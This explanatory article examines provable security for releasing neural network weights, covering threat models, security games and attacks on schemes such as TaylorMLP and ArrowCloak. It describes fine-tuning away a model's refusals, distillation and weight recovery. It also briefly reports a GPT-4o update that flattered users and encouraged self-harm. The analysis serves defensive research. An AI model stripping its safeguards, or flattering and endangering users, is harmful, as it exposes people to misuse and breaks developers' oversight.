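# Provable security for releasing neural network weights

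## What a weight-release scheme is and what it promises

A neural network computes its outputs using a long list of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the network on data. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model, copy it and train it further. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights on the internet for anyone to download. A weight-release scheme is a procedure for publishing weights with some protection. The developer alters the original weights, then publishes the altered version together with a way to run it.

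Developers of such schemes have mostly relied on informal arguments and tests. Provable security, a more rigorous method from cryptography, requires researchers to define exactly what counts as a break, then prove that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem they have good reason to think infeasible. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to model weight release in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* and found that a prominent scheme did not meet this standard of security.

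### The choice between an API and open weights

A developer who wants others to use a model usually either publishes the weights or sells access through an application programming interface (API). With an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send in prompts and receive answers.

With an API, the developer stays in control and can charge for each use, filter content and cut off customers who break the rules. But users must hand over their data. A hospital that wants to use a model to assess a patient has to send the patient's record to another company. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) point out in *OML* that the API's owner can also filter inputs, change outputs or swap the underlying model without asking, and that users have no way to check.

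With open weights, the hospital runs the model on its own machines and the record never leaves the building. The developer, however, loses nearly all control. It cannot charge for use or enforce its terms except through the courts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that a developer can slow a model's spread by halting downloads but cannot reverse the release. Users can easily disable any content filter released with the weights.

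Cryptographic protocols can hide the user's data from the developer and the developer's weights from the user during a computation. According to Yang and colleagues, these protocols are orders of magnitude slower than ordinary use, too slow for large language models at scale. Researchers are therefore interested in faster schemes that fall between offering an API and publishing the weights.

The question has become pressing because open-weight models are now close to the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November.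 Companies may have reached the same scores sooner with models they kept private. The lag is longer on cyber tasks, where Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind.

Attackers use open models despite their half-year lag. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency attributed the fall in attackers' costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Because such resellers exist, keeping weights on a server does not by itself prevent criminals from using a model. The agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good practice would prevent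 nearly all of what it had seen.

### Layers, fine-tuning and LoRA

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each piece of text as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between the vectors. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate with the attention layers and process each vector separately. Much of the research on hiding weights concerns the MLP layers.

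In its simplest form an MLP layer takes a vector x and computes

y = U · Act(Vx + b) + c.

The matrix V turns x into a longer vector, whose entries are the hidden units, and b shifts each of them by a constant, its bias. The activation function Act then bends each entry separately. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally the matrix U combines the hidden units into the output and c shifts the result. Without the activation function the whole layer would collapse into a single matrix multiplication. V, b, U and c are all weights. (Many current models add a third matrix and drop the constants.)

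Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. The person doing it chooses examples of the behaviour they want and a loss, a number that is high when the model's outputs are far from those examples. An algorithm then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can use it to teach the model to comply again.

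Full fine-tuning changes every weight of a model, which takes a lot of memory when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs less because it keeps a weight matrix M fixed and trains only two thin matrices, B and A. Their product is added to M, so the layer uses M + BA. In Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023, the matrix U of one MLP layer has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, or about 45 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, they have 120,832 entries in total, or 0.27 per cent as many. An attacker can do this training on one rented graphics card, so a developer who defends only against full fine-tuning has not accounted for the easier attack.

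### Four promises

People who speak of "secure" weight release may mean any of four things.

A scheme may promise to keep the original weights secret, so that users can run the published version but cannot compute the original weights from it. TaylorMLP, a 2024 scheme, aimed to do this by publishing the coefficients of a series expansion in place of some MLP weights. The motive is largely commercial. Training can cost millions of dollars, and TaylorMLP also makes the published version up to eight times slower so that the developer still has a fast original to sell.

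A weight-release scheme may promise that nobody can use the model without the owner's permission. In the design of Cheng and colleagues, the published model gives good answers only when the user supplies a token that the owner has issued for that particular input. To get a token, the user sends the owner a value computed from the prompt. This value can be a cryptographic commitment, which ties the user to one prompt without revealing it. A hospital could then keep its records in the building, but it would depend on the owner to keep issuing tokens. An attacker defeats the scheme by building any equally good model that runs without tokens, whatever its weights, so keeping the original weights secret is not enough.

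Safety researchers more often use "secure" to mean that harmful fine-tuning is hard. Their attacker already has a working model and wants to remove its refusals, not recover the original weights or avoid a fee. A model's ability to withstand this is called tamper resistance, and current models have little of it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes are enough to undo current methods of fine-tuning a model to resist tampering.

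The last meaning is that the developer can show ownership later. The developer may hide a watermark in the weights or outputs, which is a statistical signal that only the developer knows how to test for. Or it may train in a fingerprint, which is a secret prompt that triggers a telltale response from the model. Neither prevents unauthorised use, but both help a developer who finds its model inside someone else's product and wants to enforce a licence. The UK AI Security Institute expects that people can get around weight watermarks with some effort, but still thinks they are useful, as human fingerprints are to the police.

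A developer can keep one of these promises and break the rest. A watermark may let the developer prove ownership of a model that anyone can download, but it does nothing to stop someone with a graphics card from using the model to plan a poisoning. A claim that a scheme is "secure" therefore needs to specify which promise it concerns.

### The five algorithms

Yang and colleagues describe any weight-release scheme as five algorithms, each of which may use random choices.

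- Train takes a dataset D and returns the original weights W.
- Run takes W and an input x and returns the model's output y.
- KGen takes nothing and returns a pair of keys, a secret key sk for the developer and a public key pk for users. Either may be empty.
- Release takes sk and W and returns the published weights W′.
- Run′ takes pk, W′ and x and returns an output y′. This is what users run at home.

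For example, a toy model might have one input, two hidden ReLU units, and one output, and Train might return the seven numbers in the middle column.

| Weight | Original W | Published W′ |
|---|---|---|
| Into unit 1, and its bias | 2, 1 | 20, 10 |
| Into unit 2, and its bias | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Out of unit 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Out of unit 2 | −4 | −2 |
| Final constant | 1 | 1 |

On the input 2, Run computes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 for the first unit and 1 × 2 − 1 = 1 for the second. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 3 × 5 − 4 × 1 + 1 = 12.

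KGen now draws two positive factors at random, say 10 and 2, as the secret key, and leaves the public key empty. Release multiplies each unit's incoming weights and any bias by that unit's factor and divides its outgoing weight by the same factor. The right-hand column shows the result. Run′ uses the ordinary arithmetic, so the units equal 50 and 2 and the output is 0.3 × 50 − 2 × 2 + 1 = 12, as before. The output is unchanged on every input because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor.

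A scheme is correct when the published version gives the same results as the original. Language models pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the very same weights can differ. Yang and colleagues therefore choose a measure of distance and count two results as the same when the distance between them is at most some small threshold. A scheme is correct for a given dataset if, when one runs KGen, Train and Release and draws an input x, the outputs of Run(W, x) and Run′(pk, W′, x) are the same in this sense with probability 1. The toy scheme meets this definition with a distance of zero.

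Correctness is a weak requirement. It puts no limit on how slow Run′ may be, and a developer who publishes W unchanged satisfies it.

The five algorithms fit the promise of secrecy best. If use requires permission, the scheme also needs an algorithm for the owner to issue tokens, and its correctness condition can cover only inputs that come with a valid token. To show ownership, the developer needs an algorithm that tests a suspect model. Tamper resistance needs no extra algorithm on the developer's side, but its definition must specify what fine-tuning the attacker may do and which results count as harmful.

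### What a security proof consists of

Encryption gives a small, complete example. In a simple cipher, the sender and receiver share a secret key k of n bits. A public procedure G, called a generator, stretches k into a much longer string of bits, G(k), that looks random. To encrypt a message, the sender flips each bit that lines up with a 1 in G(k). If the message is 0110 and G(k) begins 1100, the ciphertext is 1010. The receiver uses k to flip the same bits back.

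Cryptographers define security for this cipher with a security game, a fixed experiment between a challenger and an attacker. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The challenger draws a random key, tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker wins by identifying the message that the challenger chose. An attacker who cannot do this reliably, even after picking both messages, has learned nothing useful from the ciphertext.

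A blind guess wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is defined as twice the distance between his probability of winning and one half. The advantage is 0 for a guesser and 1 for someone who is always right. In a game where a blind guess has practically no chance, such as naming billions of original weights, Yang and colleagues use the probability of winning itself.

No cipher of this kind can reduce every attacker's advantage to zero. Someone with unlimited time could try all 2ⁿ keys, so the definition covers only efficient attackers, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Even an efficient attacker can guess one key at random, which gives an advantage of about 2⁻ⁿ, so the definition requires only that the advantage be negligible. This means that as n grows, the advantage eventually falls below every inverse power of n (1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on). The advantage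 from guessing is negligible in this sense, and with a 128-bit key the guess succeeds about three times in 10³⁹.

The number n is the security parameter. A cipher's designer can increase it by lengthening the key, but Yang and colleagues observe that in a weight-release scheme it is often fixed by facts such as the size of the developer's model. "Negligible" describes what happens as a parameter grows, so strictly it has no meaning for a single published model. A usable guarantee for that model has to give figures, stating that any attacker who uses less than a specified amount of computation wins with at most a specified probability.

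The cipher's security proof rests on a hardness assumption: no efficient algorithm can tell the generator's output from a truly random string. Cryptographers trust a particular generator because years of attempts to break it have failed, but they can prove that the cipher is as secure as its generator. The proof is a reduction, a method for turning any successful attack on the cipher into a successful attack on the generator.

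Suppose an attacker wins the game 60 per cent of the time, an advantage of 0.2. Someone hands us a string and asks whether it came from the generator or is truly random. We play the challenger: we let the attacker name two messages, toss a coin to choose one, encrypt it with the string, and see whether he guesses which we chose. If the string is truly random, the ciphertext is random too, whichever message we chose, so he wins exactly half the time. If the string came from the generator, he is playing the original game and wins 60 per cent of the time. We answer "generator" whenever he wins, so we give that answer 10 percentage points more often when the string came from the generator than when it is random. This breaks the hardness assumption, so if the assumption holds, no such attacker exists.

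### What "provable" means

A provably secure scheme is secure relative to a definition and, in nearly all cases, an assumption. Yang and colleagues ask that a proof for weight release include a formal description of the scheme's algorithms, explicit hardness assumptions, precise security definitions, and a rigorous argument that connects them, such as a reduction.

A poor choice of definition can do more damage than a false assumption. In the toy scheme, for example, a break could be defined as recovering every original weight to within a thousandth. Nobody can tell from the published numbers alone whether the first unit began as 2, 1 and 3 with a factor of 10, or as 4, 2 and 1.5 with a factor of 5. If the developer draws the factors from a wide enough range, and training does not make the weights predictable, an attacker has almost no chance of success, and this can be proved without a hardness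 assumption. The proof would be sound, but the scheme would protect nothing of value, because every user would still hold a model exactly as good as the original and could run, resell and fine-tune it.

A proof also covers only the mathematical description of a scheme, and the software people run can depart from it. Yang and colleagues therefore want determined attempts to break a scheme before release, as well as a proof. The timing matters more here than in most of cryptography. When a cipher fails, its users can switch to another and protect whatever they send from then on, but a developer whose release scheme fails cannot move a published model to a new scheme, because other people already have the files.

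## Stating who the attacker is and what counts as a break

A threat model is a description of the attacker whom a scheme has to withstand. For a weight-release scheme it should answer four questions:

- What does the attacker hold?
- What can he spend?
- What result counts as success?
- Which attacks does the designer leave out?

Without the answers, nobody can tell whether a later attack has broken the scheme or falls outside what its designer promised.

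*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) says it is infeasible to reconstruct the weights TaylorMLP hides from the ones it publishes, but does not specify how much computing power the attacker has or how close the reconstructed weights must be to the originals to count as a break.

Wang and colleagues also make assumptions about what an attacker wants. They expect slow text generation to deter large-scale unauthorised use. In their test on the open-weight model Llama-3-8B, one setting that preserved accuracy raised the time per token (a word or part of a word) from 0.031 to 0.228 seconds. That delay would hurt a company with thousands of customers, but someone who wants a single dangerous answer of 1,000 tokens would wait just under four minutes instead of half a minute. Users can also still fine-tune the published model by applying LoRA to the attention layers, which the scheme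 leaves unchanged, although Wang and colleagues argue that LoRA cannot be used because it needs the original weights.

### What the attacker holds

Every user holds the released weights and the public key. In Yang and colleagues' weight-recovery definition, the attacker has only these, not the training data. They also suggest a stronger version in which the attacker sees several releases of the same weights. A developer who gives each customer a differently altered copy needs the stronger version, because customers can compare their copies.

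Real attackers often have more to work with. In OML, a design in which users need a token for each input, Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access, meaning he can read and alter every parameter and every step of the computation. They also assume he has collected authorised answers to N inputs, as any paying customer would.

In *Secret Coordinates*, Choi studies a scheme that uses a secret key to rewrite the weights so that certain edits take much more computation. Choi sorts attackers by what they know. The least informed attacker doesn't know that the developer altered the weights and uses ordinary tools. A better-informed attacker knows the method but not the key. The most dangerous attacker tries to recover the key, for instance by aligning the released weights with those of a related public model. Such a model often exists, because developers commonly publish several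 versions of one model. Cryptographers normally assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, and anyone who publishes a scheme has to assume the same.

A proof can also depend on what the attacker does not know. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) hide a watermark by adding small random changes to some of the weights. They model the attacker's beliefs about the original weights as a bell curve centred on the watermarked weights, so he does not know in which direction the originals lie. The proof therefore does not apply if the developer has already published the unwatermarked version.

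### What the attacker can spend

Cryptography's "efficient" attacker is often too loosely defined for this setting. Yang and colleagues note that such an attacker could turn a deliberately slow release into a fast model by distillation, which means training a new model to copy the slow one's outputs. Their definition of security against fast use therefore allows the attacker less computation than one ordinary run of the released model.

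Researchers who study harmful fine-tuning often measure an attacker's effort in training steps, which can make a weak barrier look strong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the training examples might be a bigger obstacle, but they say it is unclear how much bigger.

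Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, its researchers set an explicit budget for the attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect harmful data and a seven-figure dollar sum for computing, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. These limits are specific enough to be useful. For example, an attack that costs $50,000 and needs only those skills clearly falls within them.

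The attacker's assumed budget should be that of the most capable group likely to share its results, not that of a typical criminal, because once one group uploads a model without its safeguards, anyone else can download it. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

### What counts as success

A definition of a successful attack needs a condition on the model's quality, because otherwise the attacker could win by publishing noise. Christ and colleagues let the attacker win only if he removes the watermark and the model stays good.

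Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply a similar rule to fine-tuning. Convergence-rate control means altering the weights before release so that further training progresses slowly or not at all. In their main test, the attacker tries to raise a model's score above 60 per cent on questions about hazardous biology. If the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubles in the process, they count the model as ruined and the defender as the winner.

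The table sets out the assumptions behind six schemes and definitions.

| Scheme or definition | Attacker holds | Attacker can spend | What counts as a break | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaylorMLP | Released weights | Not stated | Reconstructing the hidden weights | Not stated |
| Yang and colleagues, weight recovery | Released weights and public key | Any efficient computation | Weights within a set distance of the originals | Misuse that needs no weight recovery |
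| OML | Released model and N authorised answers | Efficient computation within a time limit | An equally good model that needs no token, or a forged token | Unlimited authorised answers |
| Secret coordinates | Released weights, and at most the method and a related public model | A set budget for a named kind of edit | An edited model that reaches a target score | Full fine-tuning, large enough LoRA, distillation, leaked keys |
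| Convergence-rate control | Released weights and harmful training data | Less than distillation or fresh training would cost | A harmful skill regained without ruining the model | Distillation, fresh training |
| Open-model watermark | Watermarked weights but not the originals | Any efficient computation | A good model without the watermark | Attackers able to train their own model |

The watermark's row omits a further restriction. When the owner has only a model's text to examine, the proof covers only attackers who limit their changes to the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue informally that other attackers would do no better, but leave proving this to future work.

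### Accidents and motivated attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish two regimes in which a developer might want to make fine-tuning harder. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the aim is to prevent accidental misuse. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own letters and find that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. Casper and colleagues confirm that even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour. In the security regime, motivated attackers with varying skill and money try to get around the protection.

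Their own method works in the safety regime, where people use ordinary training software. It fails in the security regime, because an attacker who understands the method can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and the extra computation grows only in proportion to the added size. They add that even a scheme that made training expensive would deter only attackers with little skill or money, not a state that wanted weapons. If someone shares a model with the protection removed, the scheme will not deter unskilled attackers for long either.

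A test with standard fine-tuning tools therefore supports only a claim about accidents. That claim can still be useful, for example to a developer worried about liability. But the method of Rosati and colleagues blocks harmless training as well as harmful training, so the hospital could not fine-tune its model at all.

### When to leave out distillation and fresh training

Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who have the resources to distil the model or train one from scratch. Excluding those who can train from scratch is reasonable as long as the scheme promises only to limit what the release adds to an attacker's capabilities. An attacker who can train an equally good model does not need the published weights, and no change to those weights can stop them.

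Distillation is harder to dismiss because the attacker depends on the released model. He trains a new model on its answers, which convergence-rate control leaves unchanged. The new model's weights lack the alterations that slowed training. If the released model refuses harmful requests, he can copy its general abilities first and then train the copy on harmful examples.

Leaving out distillation is fair only if distilling a good enough copy would cost about as much as the attacker's other options. A designer should estimate that cost for the specific harmful task, since the attacker may need only a narrow part of what the model can do. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their work does not address distillation. Cheng and colleagues count a distilled copy as a break and limit the number of authorised answers.

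### The attacker's saving

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make this take a lot of effort. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker's alternatives. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, aimed for models that take so much effort to misuse that an attacker "would rather start from scratch". They counted both the data and the computation the attacker would need.

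Starting from scratch is rarely the cheapest alternative, however. Henderson and colleagues themselves observe that if an equally capable open model exists, malicious actors can simply turn to it. The right yardstick is therefore the attacker's saving over his next best route:

saving = cost of the cheapest route without the release − cost of the cheapest attack on the release.

If the attack costs more than the alternative, the saving is zero.

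Suppose an attacker wants a model with a certain level of skill at a harmful task. The costs here are invented for illustration. If the developer publishes a new model without protection, the attacker needs $200 of fine-tuning to reach that level. A protection scheme raises the cost of ordinary fine-tuning to $60,000, but an attacker who understands the scheme can get around it for $5,000.

| Cheapest route without the release | Saving, no protection ($200) | Saving, ordinary fine-tuning ($60,000) | Saving, informed attack ($5,000) |
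|---|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch, $20,000,000 | $19,999,800 | $19,940,000 | $19,995,000 |
| Fine-tune a weaker open model, $40,000 | $39,800 | $0 | $35,000 |
| Fine-tune an equally good open model, $300 | $100 | $0 | $0 |

If the attacker's best alternative is a weaker open model, the scheme works against ordinary fine-tuning, because he is better off ignoring the release. With the same alternative, the scheme multiplies the cost of the informed attack by 25 but reduces the $39,800 that the release saves him by only $4,800, or about 12 per cent. If he would otherwise have to train from scratch, even the $60,000 barrier makes little difference. If an equally good open model exists, the release saves him at most $100 with or without the scheme.

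The attacker's budget matters as well as the amount the attack saves him. An attacker with $10,000 cannot afford the $40,000 route, so the $5,000 attack lets him do something he otherwise could not.

Choi measures security by a different ratio, the cost of an edit without the key divided by its cost with the key. This ratio indicates how much the key is worth to an authorised user, but a high ratio does not show that an attacker will give up. If an edit costs one cent with the key, a ratio of a thousand means it costs only ten dollars without it.

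Policy researchers make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines this as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of the analysis, which starts with the threat model and then considers the risks and defences that would exist without open models.

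Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models. They gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little once gpt-oss was out. On biology tests, it was level with the best open models or slightly ahead, and they concluded that releasing it would add little risk. They did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

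### Why release raises the bar

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with the larger gpt-oss model, which is downloaded more than three million times a month and could not have been withdrawn in the same way. Giving the weights only to approved users may not help. Meta tried this with its first Llama model, but Henderson and colleagues note that the weights leaked online.

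An attacker can therefore keep the files and wait for better methods. TaylorMLP appeared in 2024, and in 2025 Yang and colleagues recovered nearly all the hidden weights of the models they tested, spending at most $0.22 on computing per model. Even if methods don't improve, attacks get cheaper as the price of computing falls. If that price halved every two years, the $60,000 attack in the example would cost $1,875 after ten years.

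The attacker's alternatives improve too. A scheme against harmful fine-tuning stops being useful once an equally capable model is available without protection, but a developer cannot know at release when that will happen. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow, partly because later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections. A scheme that protects trade secrets or proves ownership may have to last much longer, until the weights are no longer worth stealing. A threat model should therefore state how many years the protection must last, and the designer should base the attacker's budget on what he could do at the end of that period.

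## Writing the security definitions and checking them

A designer has to turn a threat model into a security game before proving anything about the attacker. Yang and colleagues wrote three such games for weight release. The games cover recovering the original weights, getting answers with less effort than the release is supposed to require, and telling which of two models the developer released.

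The games use the five algorithms of a weight-release scheme and Same(a, b), the distance test from the correctness definition. For weights, Yang and colleagues give the example of taking a matrix norm of the difference, with a threshold of 0.001. They let the designer choose the distance and threshold for outputs.

### The three games

In the lines below, an arrow means running the algorithm on the right with fresh random choices and giving its output the name on the left. A is the attacker's algorithm.

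The weight-recovery game has five lines.

1. W ← Train(D). The challenger trains the original model on the dataset D.
2. (pk, sk) ← KGen(). The challenger draws the public and secret keys.
3. W′ ← Release(sk, W). The challenger makes the published version.
4. W* ← A(pk, W′). The attacker sees the public key and the published weights and returns his guess at the originals.
5. The attacker wins if Same(W*, W) is true.

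His advantage is simply his probability of winning. The scheme is weight-recovery-secure for D if this is negligible for every efficient attacker.

The efficient-inference game is meant for schemes such as TaylorMLP, whose published version is deliberately slow. (Inference is the usual word for running a trained model.) It starts with the same three lines and continues:

4. x ← X. The challenger draws a random input.
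5. y′ ← Run′(pk, W′, x). The challenger runs the slow published model.
6. y* ← A(pk, W′, x). The attacker returns his own answer.
7. The attacker wins if Same(y*, y′) is true.

His advantage is again his probability of winning, but he must use less computation than one run of Run′. Without that limit, he could run the published model himself.

The weight-indistinguishability game copies the security game for encryption, with two models in place of the two messages.

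1. b ← {0, 1}. The challenger tosses a coin.
2. (pk, sk) ← KGen().
3. W₀ ← Train(D).
4. W₁ ← Train(D), on the condition that Same(W₀, W₁) is false.
5. W′ ← Release(sk, W_b). The challenger releases the model that the coin picked.
6. b′ ← A(pk, W₀, W₁, W′). The attacker sees both candidates and the release, and guesses the coin.
7. The attacker wins if b′ = b.

As in the encryption game, the attacker's advantage is twice the distance between his probability of winning and one half. He has a resource limit t here too, but Yang and colleagues do not give it a value.

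### How the games are related

Yang and colleagues prove that security in either of the last two games implies security against weight recovery. Each reduction turns an attacker who recovers weights into one who wins the other game.

For efficient inference, B receives pk, W′ and x. It runs A on pk and W′ to get the weights W*, then returns Run(W*, x). If A succeeds, W* equals W, so B's answer matches the original model's and, by correctness, the published model's. B therefore succeeds whenever A does, so A's advantage is at most B's.

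Yang and colleagues state two premises for this proof. The scheme must be correct, and running A once and then the original model once must together take far less computation than one run of the published model. The proof also requires that small errors in the weights cause only small errors in the output, a premise they leave out. W* may differ slightly from W, and the published model's output may differ slightly from the original's, so the two differences together can exceed the threshold even when each is within it.

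In the indistinguishability game, B receives pk, W₀, W₁ and W′. B runs A on pk and W′, then answers 0 if A outputs W₀ and 1 otherwise. Yang and colleagues observe that B wins whenever A wins and conclude that A's advantage is at most B's. This doesn't follow from the observation alone, because B's advantage measures how far B's probability of winning exceeds one half, which also depends on how often B wins when A fails.

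Suppose A recovers the weights 40 per cent of the time. When the coin is 0, B is right 40 per cent of the time. When the coin is 1, B answers 1 and is right unless A returns something close to W₀. If that never happens, B is right 70 per cent of the time overall, an advantage of 0.4, the same as A's. In general, B's advantage is p − q, where p is A's chance of success and q is the chance that A, given a release of W₁, returns something close to W₀.

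The implication therefore holds only if q is negligible, meaning that nobody can guess a model's weights without looking at the release. If training could end in only two possible sets of weights, an attacker could pick one without looking and win the recovery game half the time, even if the release revealed nothing. The two candidates must also be more than twice the threshold apart, or a single guess could be within the threshold of both. Large models should meet both conditions easily. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) notes that training the same model several times gives different parameters each time.

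These proofs relate the games to one another but do not show that any of them is a sensible security goal. The following analysis of the printed definitions is new, except where it credits a source.

### Weight recovery is too weak

Suppose a developer trains a model from scratch and, before release, shuffles the 4,096 hidden units in one of its MLP layers. To do this, the developer puts the rows of V, the entries of b and the columns of U into the same new random order. In the toy model from the first section, this would swap the two hidden units. On the input 2, the units would then equal 1 and 5 instead of 5 and 1, and the output would still be −4 × 1 + 3 × 5 + 1 = 12.

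Shuffling the units in a hidden layer never changes the network's output, because the activation function treats every unit alike and each unit keeps its own outgoing weights. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) writes the first of these reasons as σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), where σ is the activation function, P is the shuffle and z is the vector of inputs to the activation function.

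There are 4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1 possible orders, or about 3.6 × 10¹³⁰¹⁹. Training normally starts every hidden unit from random numbers drawn in the same way and updates all units by the same rule, so no order is more likely than another. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can only guess. The scheme is therefore weight-recovery-secure as long as every two units differ enough that a wrong order fails the Same test, and the proof needs no hardness assumption.

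Yet, like the rescaled toy model, the shuffled one has the same outputs, speed and format as the original.

Yang and colleagues concede that their recovery definition is too weak to model real-world security. They keep it because failing to meet even this weak definition shows that a scheme is badly insecure.

The shuffle hides the order only if no related model is public. Developers often fine-tune a public model, which leaves most hidden units recognisable. Some schemes for phones and laptops put disguised weights on the graphics chip and keep the secret in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner should be unable to read. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes an attack on one of these schemes, ArrowCloak, which shuffles the weights and adds further disguises. The attack recovers the hidden order by comparing the disguised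 weights with the public starting model, without querying the protected model. In one test, the reconstructed model matched 98.35 per cent of the original's output.

The definition can also be too strict about what counts as recovery. Suppose an attacker recovers every weight in the 45-million-entry matrix of Llama 2 7B described earlier to within a millionth. If the distance is the square root of the summed squared errors, it can still reach 0.0067, so he loses under the example threshold of 0.001 even though his copy is practically perfect. For their own attack on TaylorMLP, Yang and colleagues counted a weight as recovered if its error was below 1 per cent. About a million of the 403 million protected weights in one model, OPT-1.3B, did not meet even this looser standard, so the attack would probably have counted as a failure under the example threshold.

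Researchers studying model theft through APIs met the same problem earlier. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues call exact recovery "purely a strawman", because many different sets of weights give identical behaviour. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) lists several ways to produce such sets besides shuffling and rescaling, such as merging two identical units or deleting a unit whose output the next layer doesn't use.

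Jagielski and colleagues offer three replacement definitions. The first requires the attacker's copy to agree with the original on every input, the second requires agreement on most inputs of a certain kind, and the third requires only that the copy do the task as well as the original. Carlini and colleagues relax the first by requiring that the outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs.

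None of these carries over to weight release unchanged. An attacker on an API starts without a model, so a working copy is a gain, but anyone who downloads a correct release already has one. The winning condition therefore has to include whatever the release is meant to withhold. If that is speed, the attacker should win only by returning weights W* that the ordinary, fast Run can use, with Run(W*, x) matching Run(W, x) on all but a fraction δ of inputs. The shuffled model fails this test because the attacker can return W′ as it is.

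Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking whether two networks agree on every input is NP-hard, so no known method lets a challenger do it efficiently in every case. A challenger can use random inputs to test the looser condition that the networks agree on most inputs. If they disagreed on more than 1 per cent of inputs, the chance that they would agree on all 300 random inputs would be below 5 per cent.

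### Efficient inference is too strict about speed

Under the efficient-inference definition, a scheme is insecure if an attacker can save any computation, even 1 per cent. Yang and colleagues themselves point out that quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits, can count as a valid attack. Software engineers routinely find 1 per cent savings in any program, so a developer could hardly promise that none exist.

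Users can avoid TaylorMLP's delay even more easily, because it comes from adding up the terms of its series. Wang and colleagues measured 0.324 seconds per token on Llama-3-8B with terms up to order 8, and 0.134 seconds with terms up to order 4. The average score on four tests was 0.441 for the slower version and 0.440 for the faster one, the same as the original model's. The lower-order coefficients do not depend on where the series stops, so a user who receives the slower release can ignore the terms above order 4 and generate text 2.4 times as fast without recovering any weights.

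Whether such shortcuts win the game depends on how close two outputs must be to count as the same. One measure of closeness is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how differently two models spread probability over the same text. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports a KL divergence of about 0.1 bits per byte between copies of a small model, Pythia 410M, that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The median between 50 popular models and their 8-bit quantised versions was 0.44 bits per byte.

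If the threshold is 0.5, a typical quantised copy wins the game, but a model trained separately on the same data might also pass as the original. If it is 0.05, the quantised copy loses and the separately trained model doesn't pass. The two figures come from different models, so they are only a rough guide. Still, a designer who doesn't set the threshold hasn't settled whether quantisation breaks the scheme.

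The game also doesn't account for guessing. If the model answers "yes" to half of the inputs, an attacker who always returns "yes" wins half the time while using almost none of its budget. No change to the weights can prevent this. The advantage should be the attacker's success rate minus that of the best attacker who has the same budget but has never seen the release.

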